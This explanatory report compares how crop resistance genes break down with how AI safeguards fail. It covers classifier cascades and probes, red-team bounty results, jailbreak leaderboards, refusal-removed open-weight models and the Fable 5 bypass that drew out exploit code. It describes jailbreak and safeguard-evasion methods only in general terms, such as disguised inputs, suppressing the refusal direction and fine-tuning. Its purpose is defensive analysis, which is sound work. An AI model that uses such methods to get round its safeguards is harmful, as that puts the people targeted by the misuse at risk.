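*Combining Selective Pressures to Enhance the Durability of Disease Resistance Genes* lists independence as one of several conditions for a lasting pyramid. The pathogen population should also contain no strains that already escape one of the genes, and none of the genes should have failed in the field before. Wheat stem rust shows why past failures matter. A strain called Ug99, first detected in Uganda in 1998–1999, could infect wheat with the widely grown gene *Sr31*. According to *Resistance Gene Pyramiding in Wheat (Triticum aestivum L.)*, its descendants then overcame *Sr24* and *Sr36*, which breeders had used as replacements. When breeders release genes one after another, the pathogen can acquire mutations one at a time instead of needing a rare double mutation.

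### When pyramids did not win

Breeders with two resistance genes can put both in the same plant (a pyramid). They can also sow two varieties with one gene each, either in different fields (a mosaic), together in the same field (a mixture), or in alternate years (a rotation). *Mosaics, mixtures, rotations or pyramiding* (Rimbaud, Papaïx and colleagues, 2018) compared these four strategies in 180,000 computer simulations. Each covered about 150 fields over 48 growing seasons, with a fungus modelled on cereal rusts.

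When the chance of each escape mutation was 1 in 10 million, no pyramid failed, while the other strategies sometimes lost one or both genes. When the chance was 1 in 10,000, mosaics, mixtures and rotations lost both genes within one season in almost every run. Pyramids lasted all 48 seasons in 30 per cent of runs, and more than one season in most of the remaining runs. Strains with both mutations appeared after about six months on average, but took 14 years to infect a resistant plant. They first had to survive the gap between seasons and compete in fields of ordinary plants, where their mutations could be a handicap.

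Pyramids did worse on a different measure, how often a "superpathogen" able to overcome both genes became established. When mutations were frequent and the handicap cut infection of ordinary plants by 75 per cent, this happened in 49 per cent of runs with pyramids, 41 per cent with rotations, 11 per cent with mosaics and 9 per cent with mixtures. A strain with both mutations has no competitors in a field planted with a pyramid. In a mosaic or mixture, its two handicaps put it at a disadvantage against strains that carry only the one mutation they need.

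This is a limited disadvantage for pyramids, because the mosaics and mixtures had usually lost both genes already, to two separate strains. Pyramids also controlled disease best over the whole simulation. Rotations came next, and were best once every resistance had failed.

The simulation favoured pyramids in some ways, because Rimbaud and colleagues assumed that the mutations were independent, that no escaping strain existed at the start and that the fungus did not reproduce sexually. Sexual reproduction could bring two mutations together. Field evidence is scarce because a fair comparison needs large areas and many years. *Pyramiding, alternating or mixing* describes a three-year trial on peppers that tested two genes against root-knot nematodes, which are microscopic worms. Only the pyramid completely prevented worms that could overcome the resistance from emerging.

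### Anthropic's later classifiers

Cunningham and colleagues tested three successors to Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, which used separate classifiers for requests and replies. The simplest successor replaces those two with a single exchange classifier, which checks the request and then keeps checking the reply as the model writes it, in the context of the whole conversation.

The next system was a cascade of two exchange classifiers. A small one checks all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a larger one, which decides whether to block it. The small classifier costs about a third as much to run as the large one and passes on about 10 per cent of traffic. The cascade therefore costs about 0.43 times as much (1/3 + 0.1) as running the large classifier on everything.

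The final system, which Cunningham and colleagues call production-grade, replaced the small classifier with a linear probe. A linear probe multiplies each of the model's activations by a fixed weight and adds up the results to get a score for harmfulness. The model has to compute its activations anyway, so the probe costs almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. The probe passes on about 5.5 per cent of traffic, and the system then combines its score with that of a larger classifier:

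final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Anthropic paid outside testers to attack all four systems. The table shows the number of serious flaws, which are attacks that obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. An answer counted as detailed if its score for detail was at least half that of an unprotected model's answer. Compute figures are relative to the original pair of classifiers.

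| System | Serious flaws | Test queries | Flaws per 1,000 queries | Computing cost | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and reply classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Production system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

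The fall in cost is large and easy to explain, although part of it came from newer classifiers and more efficient software. The fall in flaws is less certain. If the exchange classifier were no more robust than the original pair, we would expect the 15 flaws found in the two systems to split roughly in proportion to the number of queries each received, with about 11 in the pair and 4 in the exchange classifier. There would still be about a 25 per cent chance of finding two or fewer in the exchange classifier, so the difference could easily be luck.

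The production system's single flaw is also weak evidence by itself. If the system were no better than the original pair, it would still have had one flaw or none about 15 per cent of the time. The three later systems together had 8 flaws in 993,000 queries. If they were no better than the original pair, they would have done that well about 4 or 5 per cent of the time. Even this calculation assumes that the flaws were independent, but one skilled tester may find several.

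The time needed to find flaws doesn't rise steadily either. The four attacks on the original pair that worked on all eight questions took an average of 27 hours each to find, and the only such attack on the exchange classifier took 100 hours. The five serious flaws in the cascade took an average of 33 hours each, and the one in the production system took 30, though neither system had a flaw that worked on all eight questions. Testing of the production system totaled an estimated 1,736 hours.

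Other things changed between the tests. The exchange classifier used a larger model to check replies than the original pair did, so part of any improvement may have come from size rather than from seeing the whole conversation. Before testing the cascade, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, raised the maximum reward to $35,000 and gave testers sample questions with marking guides. It also stopped charging queries against testers' credits, which may have encouraged them to send more queries for each flaw.

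Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools. Finding no universal jailbreak in the programme therefore doesn't show that none existed, and the same caution applies to the production system.

### A cascade is not a pyramid

A pathogen has to escape every effective gene in a pyramid, but an attack on a cascade succeeds if either stage misses it. Suppose the small classifier passes 98 per cent of attacks to the large one, which blocks 95 per cent of those. The cascade then stops about 93 per cent of attacks (0.98 × 0.95), slightly less than the large classifier might stop alone.

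A system that blocked a message whenever either classifier flagged it would be more like a pyramid of resistance genes. If the classifiers' errors were independent, the same figures would mean that it missed only 0.1 per cent of attacks (0.02 × 0.05). But Anthropic's small classifier flags about a tenth of all traffic, so this system would refuse at least a tenth of ordinary users' messages. An extra filter usually blocks some harmless requests, a drawback that an extra resistance gene in a crop doesn't normally have.

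The cascade avoids this problem because a false alarm at the first stage only triggers a closer check, so developers can make that stage very sensitive. The extra stage therefore does more to save money and reduce unnecessary refusals than to add protection.

### Do the layers make different mistakes?

The probe gives the best evidence that a different kind of check can help. Cunningham and colleagues compared classifiers on about 7,000 recorded exchanges in which testers had tried to obtain dangerous information. Adding a second, even smaller external classifier to a small one reduced successful attacks only modestly, while adding the probe instead reduced them much more. The probe's scores were also less correlated with the first classifier's scores than the second classifier's were.

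All of them were trained on the same kind of examples, so the difference probably came from their inputs. An external classifier receives only the text, while the probe also uses the protected model's internal processing of it. This might help because, as Zhao and colleagues found, a model can detect harm even when it doesn't refuse. However, the recorded attacks did not target the new combination. The researchers also chose the best weighting using the same exchanges they used to measure its performance, but equal weighting did nearly as well, so this choice probably made little difference.

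Alotaibi and Ahmed got a much less encouraging result when they tested a stack of seven safeguards on Vicuna 7B, an older open-weight model. The stack included a guard classifier, two probes, a system prompt that encouraged refusal, and filters for unusual text. The tests used 100 harmful requests and attacks that adapted to each safeguard.

They first ran the same attack twice on the model with no safeguards. The two runs succeeded on many of the same requests, with a correlation of 0.62, so some requests are easier to get answered than others. They then compared which requests got past each safeguard. None of the 21 pairs of safeguards had a correlation that they could distinguish from 0.62. The safeguards did not fail independently, but the difficulty of the requests may explain much of that without any shared weakness.

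This comparison used a different attack for each safeguard, so it doesn't show whether one message would get past two of them. When the researchers gave all the safeguards the same messages, four of the seven almost always let the model's original answer through. When they attacked the whole stack at once, more attacks succeeded than expected from the separate results, wherever the data allowed a clear comparison. The stack also refused 83 per cent of harmless requests, compared with the 60 per cent expected.

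One of the seven safeguards, the guard classifier, provided most of the protection. It cut the success rate of the main attack from 74 to 3 per cent. One other safeguard lowered the rate from 74 to 65 per cent, and the remaining five made no measurable difference. The guard classifier was less effective against another kind of attack, letting through 19 per cent.

Access to a model's activations doesn't by itself make a probe robust. One of Alotaibi and Ahmed's probes was good at separating ordinary harmful requests from harmless ones, but it blocked none of the attacks because they shifted its scores into the range for harmless text. Anthropic's probe did better. It used all of the model's layers, followed the reply as well as the request, and worked alongside a strong classifier. These differences may explain the better result, but nobody has tested both probes under the same conditions.

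Layers can also share a weakness in the software that connects them. Cunningham and colleagues report that, during development, bugs in this software sometimes worked as jailbreaks. Even a perfect classifier gives no protection if a bug keeps the message from reaching it, and one such bug could disable several classifiers at once.

### How long the best-protected models hold out

Anthropic's tests compare its systems only with one another. The main public source for comparisons between developers is the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The institute, a government body, had studied more than 30 leading AI systems since 2023. It found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it tested, and the jailbroken answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

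The time needed varied widely. The institute compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests related to biological weapons. An expert took 10 minutes to break the earlier one with a publicly known weakness. The later one required a new attack and took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026) reported that the institute's team had recently needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT.

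The head of that team acknowledges that hours are an imprecise measure. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, also points out that attackers' methods improve along with the defences. If experts get faster, a rise from minutes to hours understates how much the safeguards have improved. But it is also a poor guide to how long the next attacker will need, since they may be able to reuse an attack that took an expert seven hours to develop.

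FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in California, measured resistance in money instead of time. For its *AI Security Leaderboard*, published in July 2026, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested four leading commercial models with combinations of widely known jailbreak techniques. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced tester chose another 500. They counted a combination as universal if it worked on at least 75 per cent of the requests in one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats.

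| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Average cost to find one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

The $14,000 figure comes from FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), and is a statistical lower limit, not the price of a successful attack. If none of 1,000 random combinations succeeds, the true share that would succeed could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent, though this is far below the 6.3 per cent observed for Grok 4.5. The cost estimates also apply only to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools.

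The leaderboard is consistent with the institute's finding that every system can be broken, because Timm and colleagues tested only fixed attacks. Attacks that keep adjusting to a model's responses can be more effective against strong safeguards. The automated scoring also missed about 24 per cent of successful attacks in a check against human judgements, so the counts for the weaker models are probably too low. Timm and colleagues did not check whether the answers were accurate. These problems can't explain a gap as large as 63 successes to none, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the exact counts or prices.

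### Number of layers, independence or effort

A more capable model doesn't reliably have better safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute compared models' scores on a science test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition. Differences in capability accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). The institute and Davies both conclude that resistance depends mainly on the effort developers put into building and testing defences.

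Comparisons within a single model support this. Davies reports that one model took about five hours to break on biological weapons requests but about 10 minutes on other harmful requests. The model's general ability was the same in both cases, so its developer had probably concentrated its defences on biology. Timm and colleagues found a similar pattern between two versions of Grok. The expert's combinations included ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 had at least as many as Grok 4.3 in each of the other four areas.

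But "effort" is hard to separate from the other explanations, and none of these studies measured what developers spent. Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest results to more than a year of work on layered defences at Anthropic and OpenAI. Those companies therefore had both several layers and time to test and repair them. The leaderboard's attacks targeted each product as a whole, without switching off individual layers, so the results can't show which layers mattered.

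The number of layers has the least support as an explanation for why some safeguards hold out longer. Anthropic's exchange classifier did at least as well as the two classifiers it replaced, and five of Alotaibi and Ahmed's seven safeguards added almost nothing against the main attack. There is better evidence that independence between layers helps, since adding Anthropic's probe to an existing classifier improved it more than adding another text classifier did. However, that evidence comes from one company's recorded attacks.

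Making filters independent also takes effort, because developers can't tell from two filters' designs whether they will make different mistakes, just as breeders couldn't tell from the positions of *Rlm1* and *LepR3* that both detect the same molecule. Developers have to attack the filters together, find what gets past both, and change one of them. Timm and colleagues recommend independent checks on requests, replies, written reasoning and activations, and tests that combine several kinds of attack.

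All of this applies only while the developer controls the system. The institute has seen much less progress in protecting open-weight models, whose users can leave out every external filter. Tamper-resistant training has so far had limited success.

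## After a safeguard is defeated, can it be repaired, and does the defeat spread?

A company that runs a model on its own servers can repair a safeguard for every user at once. After releasing a model's weights, a company can still publish a safer version, but the old one stays on other people's computers, and anyone who removes its refusals can share the modified model. Guo and colleagues restored refusal in a damaged model with only ten safety examples, but whoever holds a copy of a released model would have to choose to apply such a repair.

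### How altered open-weight models spread

To measure this sharing, *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) searched a leading AI model website using English, Chinese and Japanese keywords. A language model sorted the 17,727 results and rejected about 5,400 as irrelevant. The rest date from January 2024 to early March 2026.

| Kind of entry | Number |
|---|---|
| Original models with safety behaviour removed | 3,471 |
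| Compressed copies of such models | 8,164 |
| Models merged from several others | 547 |
| Datasets for removing safety behaviour or causing harm | 178 |
| Total | 12,360 |

The originals are models whose safety behaviour someone deliberately removed, for example by suppressing the refusal direction or by fine-tuning. A compressed copy stores the weights less precisely so that the model can run on an ordinary computer. There were about 2.4 copies per original overall, but one producer's 192 models had about 1,800 copies, or more than nine each, while everyone else's averaged about 1.9.

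The people who make these models and the people who copy them are mostly different people. 10a Labs found at least 1,055 producers and 1,011 redistributors, and only 24 per cent of the producers also redistributed models. If the website deletes an original, the copies remain in other people's accounts, in other formats and on other websites. 10a Labs therefore concludes that a model's availability no longer depends on the person who made it.

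The copies on the website may be easier to remove than this suggests, because three redistributors published 52 per cent of them. One of the three, which published 11 per cent, disappeared from the site along with its models after 10a Labs had collected the data. Deleting a few large accounts could therefore remove many copies from the site, though not those that people have already downloaded.

Production rose sharply in November 2025, when a new program automated work that had previously required some knowledge of a model's internals. Producers published about 89 originals a month in the 22 months before that and about 338 a month in the four and a half months afterwards. The program accounted for just over half of the new originals, both in its first month and in early 2026. Producers still made roughly 150 a month in other ways, well above the old total, so automation probably explains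 most of the increase but not all of it. The count also excludes models deleted before the search, so it may understate production in the earlier months.

Ease of installation seems to have mattered more to application developers than the number of models on offer. On the code-sharing site GitHub, 10a Labs found 1,643 applications that used or recommended a model of this kind. It classified a quarter of them as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. The rise began several months before the automated program appeared and coincided with easier ways to install the models.

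### Why an earlier count was higher

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, had already counted 11,598 "uncensored" models on the same website. The later study's lower count of 3,471 originals does not mean that the number had fallen.

The two figures count different things. Lin and colleagues included merged, compressed and duplicated models, so the closest figure from 10a Labs is 12,182, its total without the datasets. Lin and colleagues also included models that never had safeguards. The most popular model they discuss, with more than 19 million downloads, is a base model that its developer released without moderation.

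The methods differed too. Lin and colleagues mapped how 17,104 models were related to one another and to the datasets used to train them. They started with 1,218 models they knew were uncensored and used a program to infer which others were. They checked a random sample of 84, and all were uncensored. That sample can't rule out an error rate of up to about 3.5 per cent, but an error that small would hardly affect the comparison. A keyword search can miss models whose descriptions don't mention safety, and the 10a Labs search covered only models published since January 2024.

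With so many differences between the two counts, it is partly a coincidence that 11,598 and 12,182 are so close, and the gap between them doesn't measure growth. The monthly figures from 10a Labs are better evidence of growth because they come from a single method. Lin and colleagues found that 33 per cent of the models they identified had spread to five other leading platforms, which is evidence of persistence.

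### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The best-documented repair of a hosted model involves Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released to the public on 9 June 2026. Anthropic also gave a small number of trusted organisations the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, called Claude Mythos 5, for defensive cybersecurity work. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* recounts that in April, Anthropic had judged a model of similar ability too good at finding software vulnerabilities for general release. The public release of Fable 5 therefore depended heavily on its safeguards.

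Researchers at Amazon soon reported a way past them. Their method got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The US government learned of the report and on 12 June imposed export controls on both models. According to Dong Jing of the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, who relayed a Bloomberg report, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a letter requiring Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access, wherever that person was, and threatening criminal and civil penalties.

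The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, three days after their release. The Center for AI Safety describes the order as the first time the administration had required an AI company to restrict access to one of its models.

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the report with Amazon and the government and trained a new classifier. On 26 June, the government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. The Commerce Department completed its review and lifted the controls on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

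### How serious was the bypass?

Anthropic argued that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. For *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it tested weaker models on the same work. Several of them, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code.

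Anthropic also said that the method had only reached a "safety margin" around the dangerous requests. Its classifiers block many requests that are probably harmless, so that an attacker who gets slightly past them still reaches nothing dangerous. Anthropic had made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, it argued that a narrow bypass was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that applying that standard to every company would essentially stop new releases of leading models.

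The government gave much less detail. Lutnick's letter did not state a specific reason for the controls. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official later blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in addressing vulnerabilities and said it had damaged the government's trust. That complaint concerns how Anthropic responded to the problem, so the tests on weaker models do not address it.

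The Center for AI Safety argued more generally that because Anthropic considered the model too risky to release without strong safeguards, the public version could also threaten national security if people could easily get past those safeguards. This reasoning is sound, but Amazon's report shows only one way to obtain work that other models already did. It doesn't establish that people could easily reach the abilities that made Mythos 5 risky.

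Anthropic's comparison is strong evidence about the vulnerabilities in the report but weaker evidence about what the same method might have found in more difficult software. Anthropic also had a stake in the result, since its own product was in question. It says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The bypass looks minor on the published evidence, but the government may have had unpublished concerns.

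### Scoring the severity of a jailbreak

The dispute was hard to settle partly because the industry had no agreed way to describe how bad a jailbreak was. In early July, Anthropic published a draft scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, which it had worked on with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informative) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak's level depends on its scores on four axes.

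| Axis | What it measures | What gives a score of 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | Existing tools can do the same |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or kinds of attack the same technique works on | It works on only one vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort and skill it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack | Not specified in the published description |
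| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret |

The four scores add up to a provisional level, which the assessor can raise but not lower. But if the capability gain is 0, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, no matter how broad or easy to use it is.

Breadth is the most relevant axis for single-feature safeguards. If many refusals depend on one feature, changing that feature should allow many kinds of harmful request at once, and so score highly on breadth. A narrow technique may exploit an oversight that affects only one task. But a high score can't prove that a safeguard depends on a single feature, because a broad technique might work in different ways on different requests.

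Breadth also affects how much harm a jailbreak can do. A cyberattack usually takes several steps, such as finding a weakness, writing code to exploit it and moving through the victim's network. A technique that gets help with only the first step leaves the attacker to do the rest, while a broad one is more likely to get help with every step. A narrow technique can still be very dangerous if it reveals one unknown flaw in software that millions of people use. It would score 0 for breadth, but Anthropic lets the assessor raise the final level in such cases.

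The capability score depends on when someone assesses the jailbreak. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. The flaw became public in December 2021, and a jailbroken model that found it before then would have given attackers a great advantage. The same result today would score 0 because ordinary security scanners now detect the flaw. IT Brief New Zealand calls this change a shifting baseline.

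Attackers already have altered open-weight models among their tools. As those models improve and spread, a jailbreak of a hosted model will score lower even if it produces exactly the same answers. The lower score would be correct, because the jailbreak would add less danger, but the overall danger would not have fallen.

If Anthropic is right that weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report, the Fable 5 bypass would be CJS-0. A government need not treat that rating as final, because the company that made the safeguard also led the drafting of the scale, and none of the scale's axes covers how well a developer responds to a warning.

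### What the new classifier blocked and what it cost

Anthropic reports that the new classifier blocks the technique described in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. When it blocks a request, the system tells the user and sends the request to the less capable Opus 4.8. When the classifier fails to block the technique, the company says, the answer may not be detailed enough to help an attacker.

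The 99 per cent figure applies to one technique that Anthropic had studied and trained the classifier to stop. It doesn't measure how well the classifier handles unreported variations. The hate-speech detectors that Gröndahl and colleagues retrained also handled predictable disguises better than unpredictable ones. Anthropic expects people to find more jailbreaks. It keeps customers' Fable 5 data for 30 days to investigate attacks, and it has started a programme for outside researchers to report them.

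The repair also made the classifier block more harmless requests during routine programming and debugging. Anthropic didn't say how many more, so outsiders can't judge whether the extra protection was worth the inconvenience. Even a small increase could affect many people, because ordinary programming requests presumably far outnumber attacks.

Developers may be able to recover some of this usefulness later. At launch, a separate classifier blocked almost all biology questions to Fable 5. Anthropic then rewrote its rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts and retrained the classifier on new examples. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this reduced biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85 per cent. Anthropic says the classifier still generally detects harmful content and research that could serve harmful ends.

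This is encouraging, but the first version blocked so much that a large improvement was comparatively easy. Fable 5 still passes requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, so it remains unsuitable for professional biology research. The result is also not direct evidence about the cybersecurity classifier, where finding a flaw to fix it can look much like finding one to exploit it.

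### The pause on new releases

A classifier that is good enough for one model may not be good enough for a more capable one. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models, its most capable ones, until it could improve its classifiers for detecting misuse. Amodei wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

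In the same essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced a separate delay of at least six weeks in training Anthropic's next model. The delay is meant to give the company time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, or how well its behaviour matches what people intend and value. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei said no safety or security incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others.

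The pause on releases fits Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt's call for safety mechanisms to keep pace with the models they protect. A successful attack on a more capable model can also do more damage, so a rate of missed attacks that was acceptable for an older model may be too high for a newer one. Anthropic can wait for a better filter because it decides when to release the model and can replace the filter afterwards.

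### Does one bypass work on several developers' models?

If one bypass works on several companies' models, each company has to fix its own. Anthropic's severity scale has no axis for how many developers' models a technique affects. Its breadth axis counts the tasks that the technique works on.

The Fable 5 episode provides little evidence about whether a defeat spreads. Anthropic stated that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to some narrow jailbreak, but different safeguards could have different weaknesses. Weaker models matched Fable 5's results, but Anthropic said that other public models could find the vulnerabilities without any bypass, so the match doesn't show that Amazon's method transfers to them.

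FAR.AI's leaderboard gives a better indication because it covers combinations of known techniques on models from four companies. Of the 500 combinations an expert chose, 385 were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 231 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If the expert used the same 500 on both models, between 116 (385 + 231 − 500) and 231 of them worked on both, or 23 to 46 per cent.

None of the 500 combinations was a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so how often a bypass transfers seems to depend heavily on how well the second model is protected. But the developers of these two models had been able to prepare for these widely known techniques, so a new one might transfer more often. Some combinations may also have worked on individual requests while falling short of FAR.AI's threshold for a universal jailbreak.

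With open-weight models, the method of removing refusal transfers more reliably than any particular message. Arditi and colleagues' method worked on all 13 models they tested, although they had to calculate the direction separately for each one. The altered models that 10a Labs counted were derived from many developers' models, about 57 per cent from Western ones and 38 per cent from Chinese ones. One producer used the automated program on 72 families of models in 79 days.

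## How closely do the AI cases match the breakdown of a resistance gene?

When a resistance gene breaks down on a farm, the pathogen changes and the plants don't. Some AI safeguards fail in the same way, but others fail because someone alters the model they protect, so each case needs its own comparison with crops.

A brief literature search found no published comparison between crop resistance genes and AI safeguards, though a wider search might find one. Some papers draw on related areas of biology. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) compares how strategies spread among AI agents with how antibiotic resistance spreads among bacteria, and *R²AI* (2025) cites research on how hosts and pathogens evolve together.

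### Which side changes

In Flor's table, a plant resists only if it has the detector and the pathogen has the molecule the detector responds to. The table below sorts the AI cases by the same two conditions.

| AI case | Detector | What it responds to | Why the defence fails | Closest crop case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded or encoded message | Intact | Missing | Nothing sets the detector off | Fungus that has lost *AvrLm1* |
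| Input that suppresses refusal | Intact | Present | Something else in the message blocks the response | Tomato wilt fungus with *Avr1* |
| Refusal direction removed | Largely intact | Present | Recognition no longer leads to refusal | Rice without *RGA4* |
| Fine-tuned model | Largely intact | Present | New training outweighs refusal | Seed stock that has lost its resistance gene |

Disguised messages fit Flor's table without modification. A filter that misses "cas1no" still catches the normal spelling, just as *Rlm1* still protects oilseed rape from any spore that carries *AvrLm1*.

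Removing the refusal direction is more like deleting RGA4, one of a pair of rice resistance genes, than deleting a resistance gene that works alone. Zhao and colleagues found that models recognise harm largely separately from refusing, so the edit probably leaves much of the recognition in place. Petit-Houdenot and Fudal describe how rice uses two proteins, RGA5 and RGA4, to detect certain strains of the blast fungus. RGA5 binds the fungal protein, and RGA4 triggers cell death. RGA5 suppresses RGA4 until the fungal protein arrives. The defence needs both, so a plant without RGA4 would presumably still bind the fungal protein but fail to respond.

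A farmer has no reason to want a plant that has lost its resistance, because the farmer bears the loss. A person who removes refusal from a model wants the result, and any harm usually falls on someone else. Models without refusal can therefore spread because people want them, unlike plants that have lost their resistance.

Deliberate fine-tuning on harmful examples also changes the model, which is the defended side. Harmless fine-tuning is more like an accident in a seed collection. *Major Genes for Powdery Mildew Resistance in Research and Breeding of Barley* (Dreiseitl, 2025) describes Abyssinian 1102, an Ethiopian barley known for a valuable resistance gene. A gene bank's stock under that name contained three different types of plant, and none had the gene. Dreiseitl blames mislabelling and contamination for mix-ups of this kind. A company that fine-tunes a chatbot on harmless data may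 likewise end up with a model that has the same name but no longer refuses the requests it used to refuse.

### When the attacker suppresses the defence

Inputs that suppress the refusal direction don't fit Flor's table, because it covers only one gene on each side. An extra gene can change the outcome, as it does in the soil fungus *Fusarium oxysporum*, which causes wilt in tomatoes. Tomatoes with the resistance gene *I-2* detect the fungal protein Avr2, so they should resist any strain that makes the recognisable form of it. Yet some of those strains infect them, because another fungal protein, Avr1, suppresses the recognition. When researchers deleted *Avr1* from such a strain, *I-2* tomatoes resisted it, and adding *Avr1* to a strain that the tomatoes had resisted allowed it to infect them.

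The six kinds of jailbreak that Coalson and Hong tested all weakened the refusal direction, but that alone doesn't make them equivalent to Avr1. The direction would also weaken if the model failed to detect the harm, as a filter misses a disguised word. Zhao and colleagues' measurements can distinguish the two cases. If the model's internal signal for harm stays strong while refusal weakens, as happened with some of the jailbreaks they studied, the comparison with Avr1 is reasonable. If the harm signal weakens too, the jailbreak is closer to a disguise.

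Breeders can also exploit Avr1, because another tomato gene, *I*, detects it. A strain without Avr1 avoids *I* but exposes Avr2 to *I-2*. Petit-Houdenot and Fudal report that *I-2* remained effective for 20 years in combination with *I*. The fungus can still escape *I-2* through small changes to Avr2 that leave the protein working.

The AI counterpart would be a detector that responds to the suppression. An obvious sign to look for would be a strong harm signal combined with weak refusal. Zhao and colleagues' detector already uses the harm signal. It is unclear whether such a pair would last as well as the tomato genes did, since an attacker could look for inputs that weaken both signals.

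### What escape costs

Even within one fungal species, escaping some resistance genes can harm the fungus much more than escaping others. The gene *AvrLm1* is relatively dispensable to the stem canker fungus. *Fitness cost of virulence differs between the AvrLm1 and AvrLm4 loci* found that losing it does some harm, but Petit-Houdenot and Fudal rate its contribution to infection as low and dependent on the plant variety.

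*AvrLm4-7* matters much more to the fungus. Two resistance genes, *Rlm4* and *Rlm7*, detect the protein it encodes. The fungus needed only a point mutation, a change to a single letter of DNA, to escape *Rlm4* while keeping the protein. The altered protein retains its overall structure, and plants with *Rlm7* still detect it.

*Rlm7* was harder to escape than *Rlm1*. Breeders released it in France in 2002, and farmers grew it widely from about 2004. By 2013, varieties with *Rlm7* covered 50 to 70 per cent of the French crop, yet the share of fungal isolates able to infect them had risen only from 4 per cent in 2010 to 19 per cent. Petit-Houdenot and Fudal write that *Rlm7* began to fail in 2013. Vasquez-Teuber and colleagues date the breakdown to 2022, about 18 years after wide use began. *Rlm1* had lasted three to five years, depending on the definition of breakdown.

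The importance of *AvrLm4-7* is only one possible reason for the difference. Breeders had also put *Rlm7* into varieties with strong resistance from many other genes. The product of *AvrLm4-7* also stops the resistance gene *Rlm3* from responding to another fungal protein, so a fungus that deletes *AvrLm4-7* becomes vulnerable to *Rlm3*. The fungus still began to escape *Rlm7*, mostly through deletions and other mutations that destroyed *AvrLm4-7*. The harm to the fungus from losing the gene may have delayed the breakdown, but it didn't prevent it.

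Researchers see this variation in other diseases too. *Fitness costs associated with unnecessary virulence factors and life history traits* notes that strains that overcome a resistance gene have taken over quickly in many cases and slowly in others, which suggests the fitness cost depends on the gene and the population.

Changing a letter in "casino" does almost no harm to a spammer's message, less than losing *AvrLm1* does to the fungus. A complicated cipher can make a model's answers much less accurate, which is closer to losing *AvrLm4-7*. The ideal disguise for an attacker is something like the *Rlm4* mutation, which defeats the detector and leaves the content working. Zhu and colleagues found that such disguises exist for current models.

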